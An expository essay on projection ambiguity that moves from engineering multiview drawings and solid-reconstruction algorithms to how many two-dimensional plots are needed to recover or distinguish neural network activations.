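# Projection ambiguity in plots of model internals: what several two-dimensional views can and cannot recover

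## What a projection keeps and what it discards

Projection ambiguity means that different objects can produce the same flat picture. A ball and a disc seen face-on both have a circular outline, so the outline alone can't show which one was drawn. Engineers deal with this by drawing the object from several sides, usually the front, the top and one end. Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem on a larger scale, because they use two-dimensional plots to look at points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Whether extra views can recover what one plot hides, as they do for engineers, depends on exactly what a single plot loses.

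### Two ways to flatten a solid

In *Planar Geometric Projections and Viewing Transformations* (1978), a survey written for computer graphics, Carlbom and Paciorek construct every planar projection from straight lines called projectors. One projector passes through each point of the object, and the point's image lies where the projector meets the picture plane. In a perspective projection, all the projectors meet at the centre of projection, where a viewer's eye would be. If that centre is infinitely far away, the projectors are parallel. If they also meet the plane at right angles, the projection is orthographic.

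With the picture plane set square to the z axis, orthographic projection just deletes a coordinate:

(x, y, z) → (x, y)

The points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) both land on (1, 2), although nine units lie between them.

Perspective projection divides by depth instead. Put the eye at the origin, looking along the z axis, with the picture plane at distance f in front of it:

(x, y, z) → (fx/z, fy/z)

*Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a draft textbook chapter on cameras, derives perspective projection from similar triangles. The line of sight to a point at height y and depth z rises y over a distance z. It crosses the picture plane at distance f, where it has risen y′ at the same slope, so y′/f = y/z. Doubling an object's depth therefore halves the size of its image. With f = 1, the point (1, 2, 5) lands on (0.2, 0.4), and so does (2, 4, 10), which is twice as far away and twice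 as far off the axis. Film-makers use this ambiguity when they place one actor near the camera and another well behind, so that two people of ordinary size look like a wizard and a hobbit.

Perspective projection keeps straight lines straight but changes lengths and angles, and it makes parallel lines converge in the distance. Orthographic projection shows any face parallel to the picture plane at its true shape and size, which is why engineers prefer it for working drawings. Most linear plots of network data also use orthographic projection, so the rest of the argument mostly concerns it.

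### The points behind one image point

The orthographic image point (1, 2) could come from any point on the line (1, 2, t), for any value of t. The perspective image point (0.2, 0.4) could come from any point on a ray from the eye, (0.2t, 0.4t, t), for any positive t. The philosopher Berkeley, in *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision*, used this to explain why nobody sees distance directly. He described distance as a line pointing end-on at the eye, which "projects only one point in the fund of the eye", however long it is.

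The projection discards one number per point, the depth z. If z is known, the perspective formula can be inverted to give x = x′z/f and y = y′z/f. A depth camera measures z at every pixel.

A drawing of a solid contains many points, though, and each could lie anywhere along its own line of projection, independently of the others. The standard demonstration is the Necker cube, an orthographic drawing of a wire cube with all twelve edges showing. In *Observations on some remarkable optical phænomena seen in Switzerland* (1832), Necker reported "a sudden and involuntary change in the apparent position" of crystals in engravings. The corner that had seemed nearest now seemed farthest, and the crystal appeared to tilt the other way.

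The flip corresponds to replacing every depth z with −z. The drawing does not change, because it never contained z, and the new solid is still a perfect cube, because reflection preserves lengths and angles. Any of the eight corners can also move along its line of sight without changing the picture, so infinitely many crooked wire frames fit the same drawing. *Positive and negative hysteresis effects* (Liaci, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the image permits infinitely many interpretations in principle, but people flip between two, both of which assume right angles at every corner.

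The right-angle assumption reduces an infinite family of possible solids to two, which differ only by a reversal of depth (ignoring a shift of the whole cube nearer or farther). The drawing gives the horizontal and vertical components of the three edges that meet at one corner. Because the edges must be perpendicular, these components fix the product of each pair of depth components. The three products determine the three depth components up to a common sign.

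Viewers choose between them by habit. Dobbins and Grossmann (2010), in *Asymmetries in Perception of 3D Orientation*, showed six observers a series of wire cubes that rotated and could be read as seen from above or from below. When they first looked at a cube, observers reported the view from above more than 90 per cent of the time. The preference vanished when the experimenters turned the display on its side, so that the choice was between left and right. The experimenters attribute the preference to people's experience of mostly looking down on objects that sit on surfaces.

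Someone looking at a picture of a box on a table can reasonably assume that the box has right angles and is seen from above. Inferring a shape from a plot of network data also requires assumptions, but it is much less clear which ones are safe.

### Activations and planar views

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation is a point in activation space, with each number as one coordinate. The dimension of this space, d, is the length of the list, also called the width of the layer. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768.

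In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, for example, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran book passages through versions of GPT-2 and of LLaMa, a model family from Meta, and recorded activations at six places inside every block. For GPT-2 they used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, so each recording place yields 131,072 points. Their LLaMa model has a width of 4,096.

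A planar view of an activation x is the pair of numbers

y = Px

where P is a matrix with 2 rows and d columns. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and the two are perpendicular. Each number in y measures how far x extends along one of the two rows. With d = 3 and rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), this is the deletion of z from before.

Which activations share a given image y? One of them is Pᵀy, the point of the viewing plane itself that sits at y; because the rows are orthonormal, P sends it back to y exactly. Every other candidate has the form

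x = Pᵀy + r, with Pr = 0

The condition Pr = 0 gives two independent equations in d unknowns, so r can vary in d − 2 dimensions. For a solid, that is one dimension, the depth along the line of sight. For GPT-2 small it is 766, and for the LLaMa model 4,094, so each dot on the plot leaves that many numbers undetermined.

A strong enough assumption could still shrink this set, as assuming right angles did for the cube. The best-known candidate in this field is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. Ning and colleagues rely on it when choosing how to measure distance in some of their plots, but they stress that it is still a hypothesis. Even if it is true, someone choosing a view needs to know which directions matter, and the hypothesis does not identify them.

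### Choosing the view: principal components

Plotting the raw coordinates two at a time would give 294,528 different pictures for GPT-2 small, which is too many to look through. Researchers instead use a rule to choose P, usually principal component analysis (PCA).

1. Average all the activations, coordinate by coordinate, and subtract the average from each one, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.
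2. Find the direction along which the points have the greatest variance, that is, the greatest mean squared distance from the centre. This is the first principal component (PC).
3. Among the directions perpendicular to it, find the one with the greatest variance. This is the second. Carry on in the same way for as many components as needed.
4. Use two of the components, normally the first two, as the rows of P, and plot.

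Four points in a plane can illustrate principal component analysis: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is already zero. Their coordinates along the rising diagonal are 3√2, −3√2, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 9. Along the falling diagonal, their coordinates are 0, 0, √2 and −√2, which have a variance of 1. The first component is therefore the rising diagonal, which carries 90 per cent of the variance.

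In practice, a computer finds the principal components from the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The components are the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue (the amount of stretch) equals the variance along its component. The share of variance in a view is the sum of its two eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. That share is very high in some fields. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on genetic data from microbial communities, describes more than 95 per cent in the first two components as "not unusual". There is no reason to assume such a high share for activations, and if a plot omits the figure, readers cannot tell how much of the variance the plot leaves out.

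Preprocessing also affects what the plot shows. Ning and colleagues skipped centring to keep the origin in its place. Without centring, the first direction tends to point from the origin towards the middle of the cloud and shows less about how the points differ from each other. They also found that the activation at the first position of a text is often extremely long, and that a few such points can dominate the variance and squeeze the other points together. They often left those points out, and in other plots they scaled every activation to length one.

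### What separation and overlap imply

Take two activations a and b, and write u for the difference a − b. Split u into the part that lies in the viewing plane, which has length ‖Pu‖, and the remainder r, which is perpendicular to the plane. Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖u‖² = ‖Pu‖² + ‖r‖²

Since ‖r‖² cannot be negative,

‖Pa − Pb‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖

An orthographic projection never lengthens a distance. The points (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 12) are 13 apart, but they are 5 apart in a view that drops the third coordinate, since 13² = 5² + 12². Carlbom and Paciorek call the projected length of a line divided by its true length the foreshortening ratio. In an orthographic view, this ratio is always between 0 and 1.

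In a scatter plot, a gap between groups is much stronger evidence about the full space than an overlap. If two groups of points are separated by a gap of width g in the view, every point of one group is at least g away from every point of the other in the full space, whatever the unseen coordinates are. If a straight line separates the groups on the plot, extending that line in all the directions the view leaves out gives a flat boundary of d − 1 dimensions that separates them in activation space.

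Two dots can coincide on the plot because the activations are equal, or because their whole difference lies in the 766 dimensions that P discards. A view at a random angle keeps, on average, 2/d of the squared length of any difference. For a three-dimensional object, that is two thirds, so a typical distance shrinks to about 82 per cent of its true value. For GPT-2 small, it is 1/384, so a typical distance shrinks to about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components keeps the largest share of squared distance, summed over all pairs of points, of any orthographic view. It can still drop a difference completely if that difference lies along a direction of low variance, and even a small difference can matter to the network.

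Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, describe two faults of two-dimensional plots: they can hide structure that is in the data, and they can show structure that is not. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) makes a similar division for errors about single points, using "false neighbours" for points that look close but are far apart, and "tears" for points that are close but look far apart. Orthographic views easily produce false neighbours, including whole clusters that are distinct in the data but land on the same patch of the plot. They cannot produce tears, at least in terms of distance, because two activations within one unit of each other stay within one unit in every view. But they can change the ranking of neighbours. A point's nearest neighbour can drop to tenth place if nine more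 distant points land closer.

Projection is guaranteed not to increase distances only when the projectors are perpendicular to the plane. Perspective projection can increase them. With focal length f = 1, two points 0.1 units apart, both at depth 0.1, have images 1 unit apart. Parallel projectors that meet the plane at a slant can also lengthen distances, as can the equivalent for activations, a plot against two directions that are not perpendicular. Nonlinear maps such as t-SNE and UMAP are not projections and have no such guarantee, so a gap in one of them needs separate support.

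Even in an orthographic view, a real gap between points is not enough to show that the data has clusters. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) uses a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, to show that data with no clusters can still form clusters when projected onto a single direction. Consider points at randomly chosen corners of a 768-dimensional cube with edges of length one. Projected onto one edge direction, they form two tight piles, at 0 and at 1. The gap is real, since points from different piles are always at least one unit apart in the full space. But two points typically lie about 19.6 units apart whether they come from the same pile or from different ones. The piles appear because the projection discards the other 767 coordinates, and projecting onto any other edge direction would sort the same points into a different pair of piles.

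The choice of view can mislead even more when there are few points. In *High dimensionality*, Pires and Branco (2019) proved that n points in a space of at least n − 1 dimensions can be projected orthogonally to match any two-dimensional arrangement of n dots, up to stretching, as long as the dots don't all lie on one line. The points must be in general position, which rules out duplicates and similar coincidences. They demonstrated this on 400 photographs of faces with 10,304 pixels each, and on 62 tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes. In GPT-2 small, the theorem covers any such set of up to 769 activations. The danger does not stop sharply at that limit. When Pires and Branco kept only ten randomly chosen genes, a view fitted to separate tumour from normal samples still separated them noticeably, though some of that separation may reflect a real difference between the tissues.

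The 131,072 points that Ning and colleagues recorded at each place far exceed the limit. But for their plots of token position, they first averaged over passages and layers, leaving 1,024 points for GPT-2, which is of the same order as the network's width. PCA gives some protection here because it picks directions by variance, without using labels. The risk is greatest when someone searches a few hundred activations for the view that best separates two labelled groups, such as true and false statements. Such a view exists, but one would also exist if the labels were assigned at random.

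## How multiview drawings recover a solid, and when three views are not enough

Each view in an engineering drawing leaves out one dimension. A workshop can still make the part from the drawing because the views leave out different dimensions and any two of them show one dimension in common.

### The projection box

McGill University's teaching notes on engineering drawing describe the standard arrangement of views as a glass box around the object, with walls parallel to the object's main faces. The engineer draws on each wall what is visible straight through it, then unfolds the box into a flat sheet. Opposite walls often carry mirror images, so the front, top and right side views are usually enough out of the six.

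Let x be the width, y the depth from front to back, and z the height. (The earlier examples of a single view used z for depth.) A corner at (x, y, z) then appears at

- (x, z) in the front view,
- (x, y) in the top view,
- (y, z) in the side view.

The front and top views share the width, the front and side views share the height, and the top and side views share the depth. In the North American layout, the top view goes directly above the front view and the right-side view goes to the right of the front view, so each corner of the part lines up between the front view and the other two. The European layout puts the right-side view to the left of the front view. Someone who assumes the wrong layout will put features on the wrong side of the part, so every sheet must carry a symbol that identifies the layout. During the Second World War, draughtsmen had to redo British drawings of the Rolls-Royce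 Merlin aircraft engine in the American layout before a US factory could build it.

Two views are enough to locate a single corner. The front view gives x and z, and the top view adds y. Gaspard Monge, the French mathematician whose descriptive geometry is the basis of modern technical drawing, used only these two. A side view repeats y and z, so three views give six numbers for three unknowns. A real part has many corners, and the drawing doesn't show which points in different views are the same corner. The repeated coordinates help match them.

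### Matching corners between views

Suppose an object consists of just two points, and compare two possibilities:

- A: (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1)
- B: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0)

Both pairs give dots at (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the front view, which keeps x and z, and in the top view, which keeps x and y. The front view shows that one point is high and the other low, and the top view shows that one is near and the other far, but neither shows whether the high point is the near one. A dot in the front view can only match a dot in the top view with the same x, which would normally settle the question. Here both points have x = 0, so either match is possible.

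The side view shows y and z. Pair A appears there as dots at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and pair B as dots at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two pairs look different. If the points were linked, meaning that each had the same label in every view, the front and top views would have been enough.

But a third view doesn't always settle the matching. The corners of a unit cube whose coordinates add up to an even number are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each of the three views shows these points as dots at the four corners of a square. The other four corners of the cube, whose coordinates add up to an odd number, give the same three views.

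Drawings of solids contain lines as well as dots, and most wrong matches produce corners that the lines can't connect into a solid. Engineers can also add information to the drawing in several ways.

### Hidden lines, auxiliary views and sections

Engineers draw visible edges as solid lines and hidden edges as dashed lines. Appel gave the reason in an early IBM paper on drawing solids by computer: "Without specification of visibility a drawing is ambiguous."

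The ambiguity can remain even when the position of every edge in space is known. The wire frame of a flat-faced solid is the set of its corners and edges. Markowsky and Wesley (1980), in *Fleshing Out Wire Frames*, presented an algorithm that finds all the solids with a given wire frame, and there can be several. For example, a wire frame can consist of a small cube centred inside a large one, with a straight line from each corner of the small cube to the nearest corner of the large one. This is the wire frame of a block with a square tunnel through it that widens at both ends until each opening fills a whole face. The tunnel could run from front to back, from side to side or from top to bottom with the same edges.

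Every view of this block shows a small square inside a large one, with their corners connected, and the views differ only in line style. If the tunnel runs from front to back, the inner lines are solid in the front view and dashed in the top and side views. If it runs from top to bottom, the inner lines are solid only in the top view. If every line were drawn in the same style, blocks with tunnels running front to back, top to bottom, and side to side would have identical drawings.

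An auxiliary view is a projection onto a plane that isn't parallel to any wall of the box. Drafters usually use one to show the true shape of a sloping face. If a face slopes at 45 degrees towards the back, a round hole drilled at right angles to it looks like an ellipse in the front and top views, with one axis about 71 per cent as long as the other. An auxiliary view parallel to the face shows the hole as a circle. An auxiliary view can also separate corners that overlap in the standard views, because it is taken from a different direction.

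For a section view, the engineer imagines cutting the object along a plane, takes away the nearer part and hatches the cut surface. An ordinary view piles up the edges from every depth on one sheet, while a section shows where there is material at one particular depth. (The counterpart for data is a slice, which keeps only the points near a chosen plane.)

### Finding every solid that fits

*Fleshing Out Projections* (Wesley and Markowsky, 1981) extends the wire-frame algorithm to start from two-dimensional views, which can include dashed lines, cross sections and enlarged details. The difficulty depends on how the views are labelled, and some labelling conventions essentially reduce the problem to the wire-frame one. Even with no labels, the algorithm finds every flat-faced solid that fits the drawing.

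The method works up from corners to edges, faces and solids. *From 2D CAD Drawings to 3D Parametric Models* (2024) traces it to a 1973 paper by Masanori Idesawa and to the work of Markowsky and Wesley, and notes that later research mostly followed it. In *3D Solids from 2D Views*, Gujar and Nagendra (1988) describe a complete program that combines Markowsky and Wesley's steps with those of Sakurai and Gossard and adds some new tests.

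This example applies the steps to a drawing whose front, top and side views are identical. Each view is a 2-by-2 square that a cross of solid lines divides into four unit squares.

1. **Tidy the views.** The program removes duplicate lines and adds a vertex wherever two lines cross. Each window then has nine vertices: four corners, four midpoints and the centre.
2. **Find candidate vertices.** The program takes vertices from two views that agree on their shared axis, and looks in the third view for a vertex with the two remaining coordinates. The front view has a vertex at x = 1, z = 0, and the top view has one at x = 1, y = 2. The side view does have a vertex at y = 2, z = 0, so (1, 2, 0) is a candidate. All 27 points of a 3-by-3-by-3 grid pass this test.
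3. **Find candidate edges.** Two candidate vertices can have an edge between them if that edge appears in all three views, either as a line or, seen end-on, as a single vertex. A corner of a flat-faced solid needs at least three edges, so the program deletes any vertex with fewer and repeats the step. The window drawing leaves 54 edges of unit length.
4. **Find candidate faces.** Two edges that meet define a plane. The program collects all the edges in each plane and traces closed loops around them, treating a loop inside another as a possible hole. It deletes any edge that doesn't border at least two faces in different planes. It also deletes an edge that the drawing shows as dashed if no candidate face could hide it. The window drawing leaves 36 unit squares.
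5. **Find candidate blocks.** The program connects faces along their shared edges until they enclose a region of space, and discards the unbounded region outside. This gives eight unit cubes.
6. **Try the combinations.** Each block is either material or empty space. The program assembles every combination, removes the internal faces and the lines between faces that now form one flat surface, draws the three views of the result, and keeps the combination if they match the original drawing.

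The early steps of Wesley and Markowsky's approach produce a set of candidate vertices that contains every real corner of every possible solution, along with false ones. *From 2D Orthographic views to 3D Pseudo-Wireframe* (Furferi, Governi and colleagues, 2010) calls this set the "pseudo vertex skeleton". The early steps deliberately keep the false corners, which later steps can remove, because removing a real corner too early would lose a solution.

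The last step takes the most computation. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations of n blocks, so eight blocks give 255 and 27 give 134,217,727. In *Automatic Reconstruction Of A Solid From Three Orthographic Views*, Masuda and Yamaguchi (1993) identify this exponential growth as the main difficulty.

Dashed lines can reduce computation as well as ambiguity. One of Gujar and Nagendra's examples has three identical views that produce 27 candidate cubes in a 3-by-3-by-3 grid. The dashed lines represent hidden edges, so there must be cubes hiding them. This requires every cube around the centre of the front, top and side layers to be present. Any solution must therefore contain these 16 cubes, which leaves 11 undecided and 2,047 combinations to try.

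Gujar and Nagendra ran their program on twelve drawings, and nine gave a single solid. Of the eight drawings whose three views all differed, seven gave a single solid and one gave two, so three different views can still leave more than one possible solid. One drawing with two similar views gave seven. They chose the drawings to show a variety of cases, so these results can't be used to estimate how often drawings of real parts are ambiguous.

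### The even and odd cubes

The window drawing has three solutions. Label each of its eight unit cubes by its position, 0 or 1, along each axis. One solution keeps the four cubes whose coordinates add up to an even number:

(0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0)

Another keeps the four whose coordinates add up to an odd number:

(0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1)

These patterns looked the same in all three views when they were made of points, and here cubes replace the points. Each line of sight straight through the grid passes through two positions that differ by one in a single coordinate, so one is even and the other is odd. Each solid therefore has exactly one cube on every such line. Its outline is a complete 2-by-2 square in all three views, the same as for the full block of eight cubes, although it contains half as much material.

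The lines inside the outline rule out the full block, which has no cross on its faces, but they don't distinguish the two four-cube solids, which both have the cross. Any two adjacent unit squares in a view show cubes in different layers, one near and one far, so a visible edge separates them. Four of these edges make the cross. Dashed lines don't help, because every hidden edge lies directly behind a visible one. The other three walls of the box don't help either, because the same argument applies to the views from the back, below and left.

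The third solution consists of the four even cubes and a fifth at (0, 1, 0), in the back lower left corner. The even cubes hide the fifth cube completely from the front, the top and the right, but a view from the back would show it.

Outlines alone leave far more possibilities. Of the 255 combinations of cubes, 35 fill the whole square in all three views. Gujar and Nagendra also report 35 solutions among 255 combinations for a test drawing with three identical views.

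An extra view in the right direction can distinguish the even cubes from the odd ones. Viewed horizontally along the grid diagonal on which x and y increase together, the even solid has a T-shaped outline, because its two lower cubes stand one behind the other and its two upper cubes stand side by side. The odd solid's outline is an upside-down T. A section through the front layer also works. The cut surface fills the lower left and upper right squares for the even cubes, and the other two squares for the odd ones.

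This example is a less serious problem for a workshop than it looks. The odd solid is the even solid after a quarter turn about a vertical axis, so on its own it is the same object. Neither could exist as a single part, because its cubes touch only along edges, which have no thickness. If a designer makes every cube slightly larger so that they overlap and hold together, the near cubes cover a little more of each view than the far ones. The lines of the cross then shift to one side or the other, and the direction of each shift shows which cubes are in front.

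The ambiguity depends on edges at different depths lining up exactly. Wesley and Markowsky note that it is easy to construct simple drawings with a very large number of solutions, but that these drawings need a lot of symmetry and "accidental coincidences" that objects of practical interest typically lack.

### When the drawing is incomplete

Coincidences do occur in ordinary objects, though. In *PlankAssembly*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reimplemented the traditional procedure and tested it on 1,339 cabinets made of flat boards, taken from an online design platform. In one of their examples, a clean drawing matched several solids, so the program had to choose one at random and picked the wrong one.

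Most of the failures had other causes. The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boards that are correct with the share of real boards that the program finds. The traditional procedure scored 94 per cent on the clean drawings it finished, but it failed to finish 518 of the cabinets within the limit of five minutes each. Skipping the final check against the drawing made it faster and lowered the score only to 91 per cent. When the researchers deleted or altered 30 per cent of the lines, the faster version produced a result for just 54 cabinets, and its score fell to 8 per cent.

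Designers often leave out the hidden lines, which made up about 48 per cent of the lines in these drawings. Without them, the traditional procedure found only about a quarter of the boards, though almost all of those it found were correct. *GaussianCAD* (2025), a more recent method, fits a cloud of soft-edged blobs to the three views after removing all dashed lines. Its reconstructions can fail when the views are complex and very different from one another.

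Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network on about 24,000 cabinets to turn drawings directly into lists of boards. It scored 90 per cent on drawings with 30 per cent of their lines damaged, and 83 per cent on drawings with no hidden lines. It could fill the gaps with a likely design because it had learned what cabinets are usually like and its output consisted only of rectangular boards. People similarly assume right angles when they look at a Necker cube, and in both cases the assumption can be wrong for an unusual object. The test is also weak evidence about cabinets that share a drawing, because the researchers had removed cabinets with similar views from the data as duplicates.

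### Conditions for success

Three-view drawings usually work because several conditions hold at once:

- The object has only three dimensions. One view leaves one number unknown for each point, and a view from another side supplies it.
- The reader knows the direction of every view. The layout of the sheet identifies the walls of the box, and the walls are at right angles.
- Each pair of views shares an axis, and the views use the same scale. This lets the reader match corners without labels, as long as few of them have the same position along that axis.
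- The object is a bounded solid with distinct edges. Corners need at least three edges, edges need at least two faces, and the faces must enclose a volume. These rules eliminate most of the false candidates. Later algorithms extend the approach to simple curved surfaces such as cylinders, but a loose cloud of points has no edges or faces to check.
- The engineer and the reader follow the same drawing conventions. Dashed lines mark hidden edges, hatching marks cut material, and a note can replace a whole view: the symbol Ø next to a measurement means that it is a diameter, so a single view can describe a cylinder. The engineer also knows the object, and can add an auxiliary view or a section wherever the standard three would leave doubt.

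## Recovering activations when each point is tracked across views

A plot of activations has no edges or faces to check, but it has an advantage over an engineering drawing because the researcher usually knows which point is which. The plotting program keeps a list of the tokens, so it can find the same token in every view. Once the points are matched, the remaining difficulty is the number of dimensions.

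### Counting perpendicular planes

Each view supplies two of a token's coordinates. If every plane is perpendicular to all the others, no two views share a coordinate, so d/2 views supply all d coordinates. That means 384 plots for GPT-2 small and 2,048 for a model of width 4,096.

Recovering the activation is then a matter of addition. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the matrices of the views, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the token's positions in them:

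x = P₁ᵀy₁ + P₂ᵀy₂ + …

If a token in a four-dimensional space appears at (3, 1) in a plot of the first two coordinates and at (−2, 5) in a plot of the last two, its position is (3, 1, −2, 5). Squared distances add across the two plots, so two tokens 3 units apart in one plot and 4 units apart in the other are 5 units apart in the full space.

Any 384 planes whose directions together span the 768 dimensions give enough equations to solve for x, even if the planes aren't perpendicular. However, nearly parallel planes magnify small errors in the readings. Fewer than 384 planes aren't enough to recover arbitrary activations, because even with 383, an activation can change in at least two dimensions without moving its dot in any plot.

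Fewer planes are enough if the activations don't fill the space. If they all lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace, their projections onto five mutually perpendicular planes inside it determine every point, provided the computer is also given the subspace's position in the full space. PCA finds such a subspace, because all the components after the tenth have zero variance. Real activations usually have some variance along every component. If the first ten components account for 95 per cent of the variance, an activation rebuilt from five plots has a mean squared error equal to the remaining 5 per cent of the variance. In one language model, a curve that represents character counts lies mostly in six dimensions, so three planes capture most of it.

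A small sample also lies in a small subspace. Jain (2026) notes in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that n points always fit into n − 1 dimensions with every distance intact, so 50 planes are enough for 101 activations, however wide the layer is. The subspace is small because the sample is small, not because of the network, and the next activation will probably lie outside it.

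### Planes that share no axis

Views in a technical drawing share an axis because, in three dimensions, any two different planes through the origin meet along a line. In four or more dimensions, two planes can meet at a single point, with every direction in one perpendicular to every direction in the other. The plane of principal components 1 and 2 and the plane of components 3 and 4 are perpendicular in this way. A token's position in one plot doesn't restrict its position in the other, so the two dots can be matched only by knowing which token each represents.

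A researcher could make consecutive plots share an axis by plotting components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. For GPT-2 small, this takes 767 plots instead of 384, and the repeated coordinates add no information when each point is already tracked across plots.

Kvinge, Farnell and colleagues (2018), in *A GPU-Oriented Algorithm Design for Secant-Based Dimensionality Reduction*, use a test case that makes the role of the links clear. It is a closed curve in ten dimensions:

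(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 5t, sin 5t)

The ten coordinates pair up into five perpendicular planes, and without labels the curve looks like the same circle in all of them. As t runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the point goes round once in the first plane, twice in the second, and so on up to five times in the fifth. If labels match each point across the five plots, a computer can find that the angle in the second plane is always twice the angle in the first, and can rebuild the whole curve.

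### Keeping distinct points distinct

This curve occupies ten dimensions, but a single number, t, specifies a position on it, so it is a one-dimensional manifold, as a surface is a two-dimensional one. Far fewer views are enough to distinguish different points on a manifold.

In *A probabilistic Takens theorem*, Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018) give a general form of the result, which they trace to Ricardo Mañé. A closed, bounded set of points has dimension D if halving the size of the small balls used to cover it multiplies the number needed by about 2 to the power D. If k is greater than 2D, almost every linear map to k coordinates sends different points of the set to different places. For a smooth manifold of dimension m, D equals m, so 2m + 1 coordinates are enough. Hassler Whitney proved a related theorem about smooth maps in 1936.

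*Lectures on Differential Topology* (2019) proves the smooth case by dropping one dimension at a time. Two points land on each other only if the line between them runs along the dropped direction. Choosing two points on the manifold takes 2m numbers, so the directions of these lines form a family of at most 2m dimensions. The directions in h-dimensional space form a sphere of h − 1 dimensions. If h − 1 is greater than 2m, almost every direction can be dropped without any two points landing on each other. The argument stops working when h falls to 2m + 1.

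Each view has two coordinates, so 2m + 1 coordinates require m + 1 views. Two linked views are generically enough for a curve, three for a surface and four for a three-dimensional manifold. For example, the shadow of a bent wire on a wall usually crosses itself at a few points, where two different parts of the wire share one spot. In a shadow on another wall, those parts usually fall in different places.

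"Almost every" means that a plane chosen at random has zero probability of failing. Researchers don't choose planes at random, though, and the planes that fail can follow a regular pattern. Suppose someone plots the ten-dimensional curve in only its second and fourth planes. Every point t on the curve coincides with the point at t + 180 degrees in both views, so the two views together can't distinguish them. PCA would choose these two views if the coordinates in those planes were scaled up until they had the most variance.

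Some manifolds, however, need fewer dimensions than the theorem allows for. Kvinge and colleagues wrote an algorithm that compares the distance between each pair of points after projection with their true distance, and searches for the projection that makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. They ran it on 256 points each from a curve, a torus (the surface of a ring) and a three-dimensional sphere, all placed in 15 dimensions. The algorithm separated all the pairs with at most 3, 5 and 7 dimensions respectively, as the theorem predicts. It needed fewer for the torus and the sphere, which makes sense because a torus fits into three dimensions and a three-dimensional sphere into four.

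Barański and colleagues also prove that roughly half as many coordinates are enough if a few collisions are acceptable. When k is greater than the dimension of the set, almost every projection keeps points distinct, except on a subset with zero probability. A curve then needs only one view, if we ignore the crossings in the wire's shadow, and a surface needs two.

### How many views a language model might need

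To apply these counts to a language model, a researcher needs the dimension of the set on which the model's activations lie, known as the intrinsic dimension. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In 20 dimensions, this is true of about one point in a million, because nearly all the neighbours of a point lie at similar distances.

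*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this estimator to six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Each model's highest layer estimate was between about 19 and 22. If these estimates are accurate, recovery requires 39 to 45 coordinates, or 20 to 23 linked views, compared with 384 views for arbitrary points in GPT-2 small.

These estimates are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that TwoNN and a related estimator fall further below the true dimension as it grows. They also proved that the estimates don't follow the true dimension from layer to layer. Most network layers can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, so they can't raise the dimension of a set, yet the estimates typically rise in the early layers. For example, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry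 of Decision Making in Language Models*, found that across 28 models the estimates rise to a peak and then fall in later layers. The number of views calculated from such an estimate is therefore a rough guess, and probably too low.

The activations may not form a manifold at all. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested the vectors that GPT-2 assigns to tokens before its first layer. If these vectors lie on a manifold, the number of other tokens within a radius r of a given token should grow as a fixed power of r. For some tokens, the power changed by a statistically significant amount. Around the symbol #, the estimated dimension was about 53, which would call for 54 views. Mañé's theorem still applies without smoothness, because it requires only a low enough dimension, but the guarantees about noise are weaker.

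### Distinct points and recovered points

Keeping points distinct is a weaker requirement than recovering the activations. Any finite set has dimension zero, so almost every projection onto a single line keeps its points distinct. One coordinate each would be enough to distinguish the 131,072 GPT-2 activations that Ning and colleagues recorded at each place, as long as no two were identical and the computer stored enough decimal places.

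If the full curve is already known, two views can identify a token's point on it, because only one point on the curve matches the token's four coordinates. Two views of an unknown curve in GPT-2 small don't determine the other 764 coordinates, since infinitely many curves would produce the same pair of plots. For a smooth curve, two generic linked views do preserve how it is connected, so a closed loop stays closed and two separate loops stay separate.

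Nor does the theorem set a minimum distance between the images of two points. Two distant parts of a curve can pass within a hair's breadth of each other in every view, and then a small error in reading the plots leads to a large error in the recovered position. Barański and colleagues quote a bound for general sets:

recovery error ≤ C × (reading error)^β, for any β below 1 − 2D/k

For a one-dimensional set in two views, k is 4 and β must be below one half. Ignoring the constant C, a reading error of 0.0001 could then grow to about 0.01. With ten views, β can be anything below 0.9. *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2023) describes results that allow β to be arbitrarily close to 1 for a class of sets that includes smooth manifolds. But C depends on the manifold and the choice of views, and can be very large.

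When Kvinge and colleagues used PCA to reduce their ten-dimensional curve to three coordinates, one pair of points kept only 4.7 per cent of its true separation, so an error in reading the coordinates could grow about 21-fold during recovery. Their own algorithm raised the figure to 16.8 per cent, which still allows errors to grow about sixfold.

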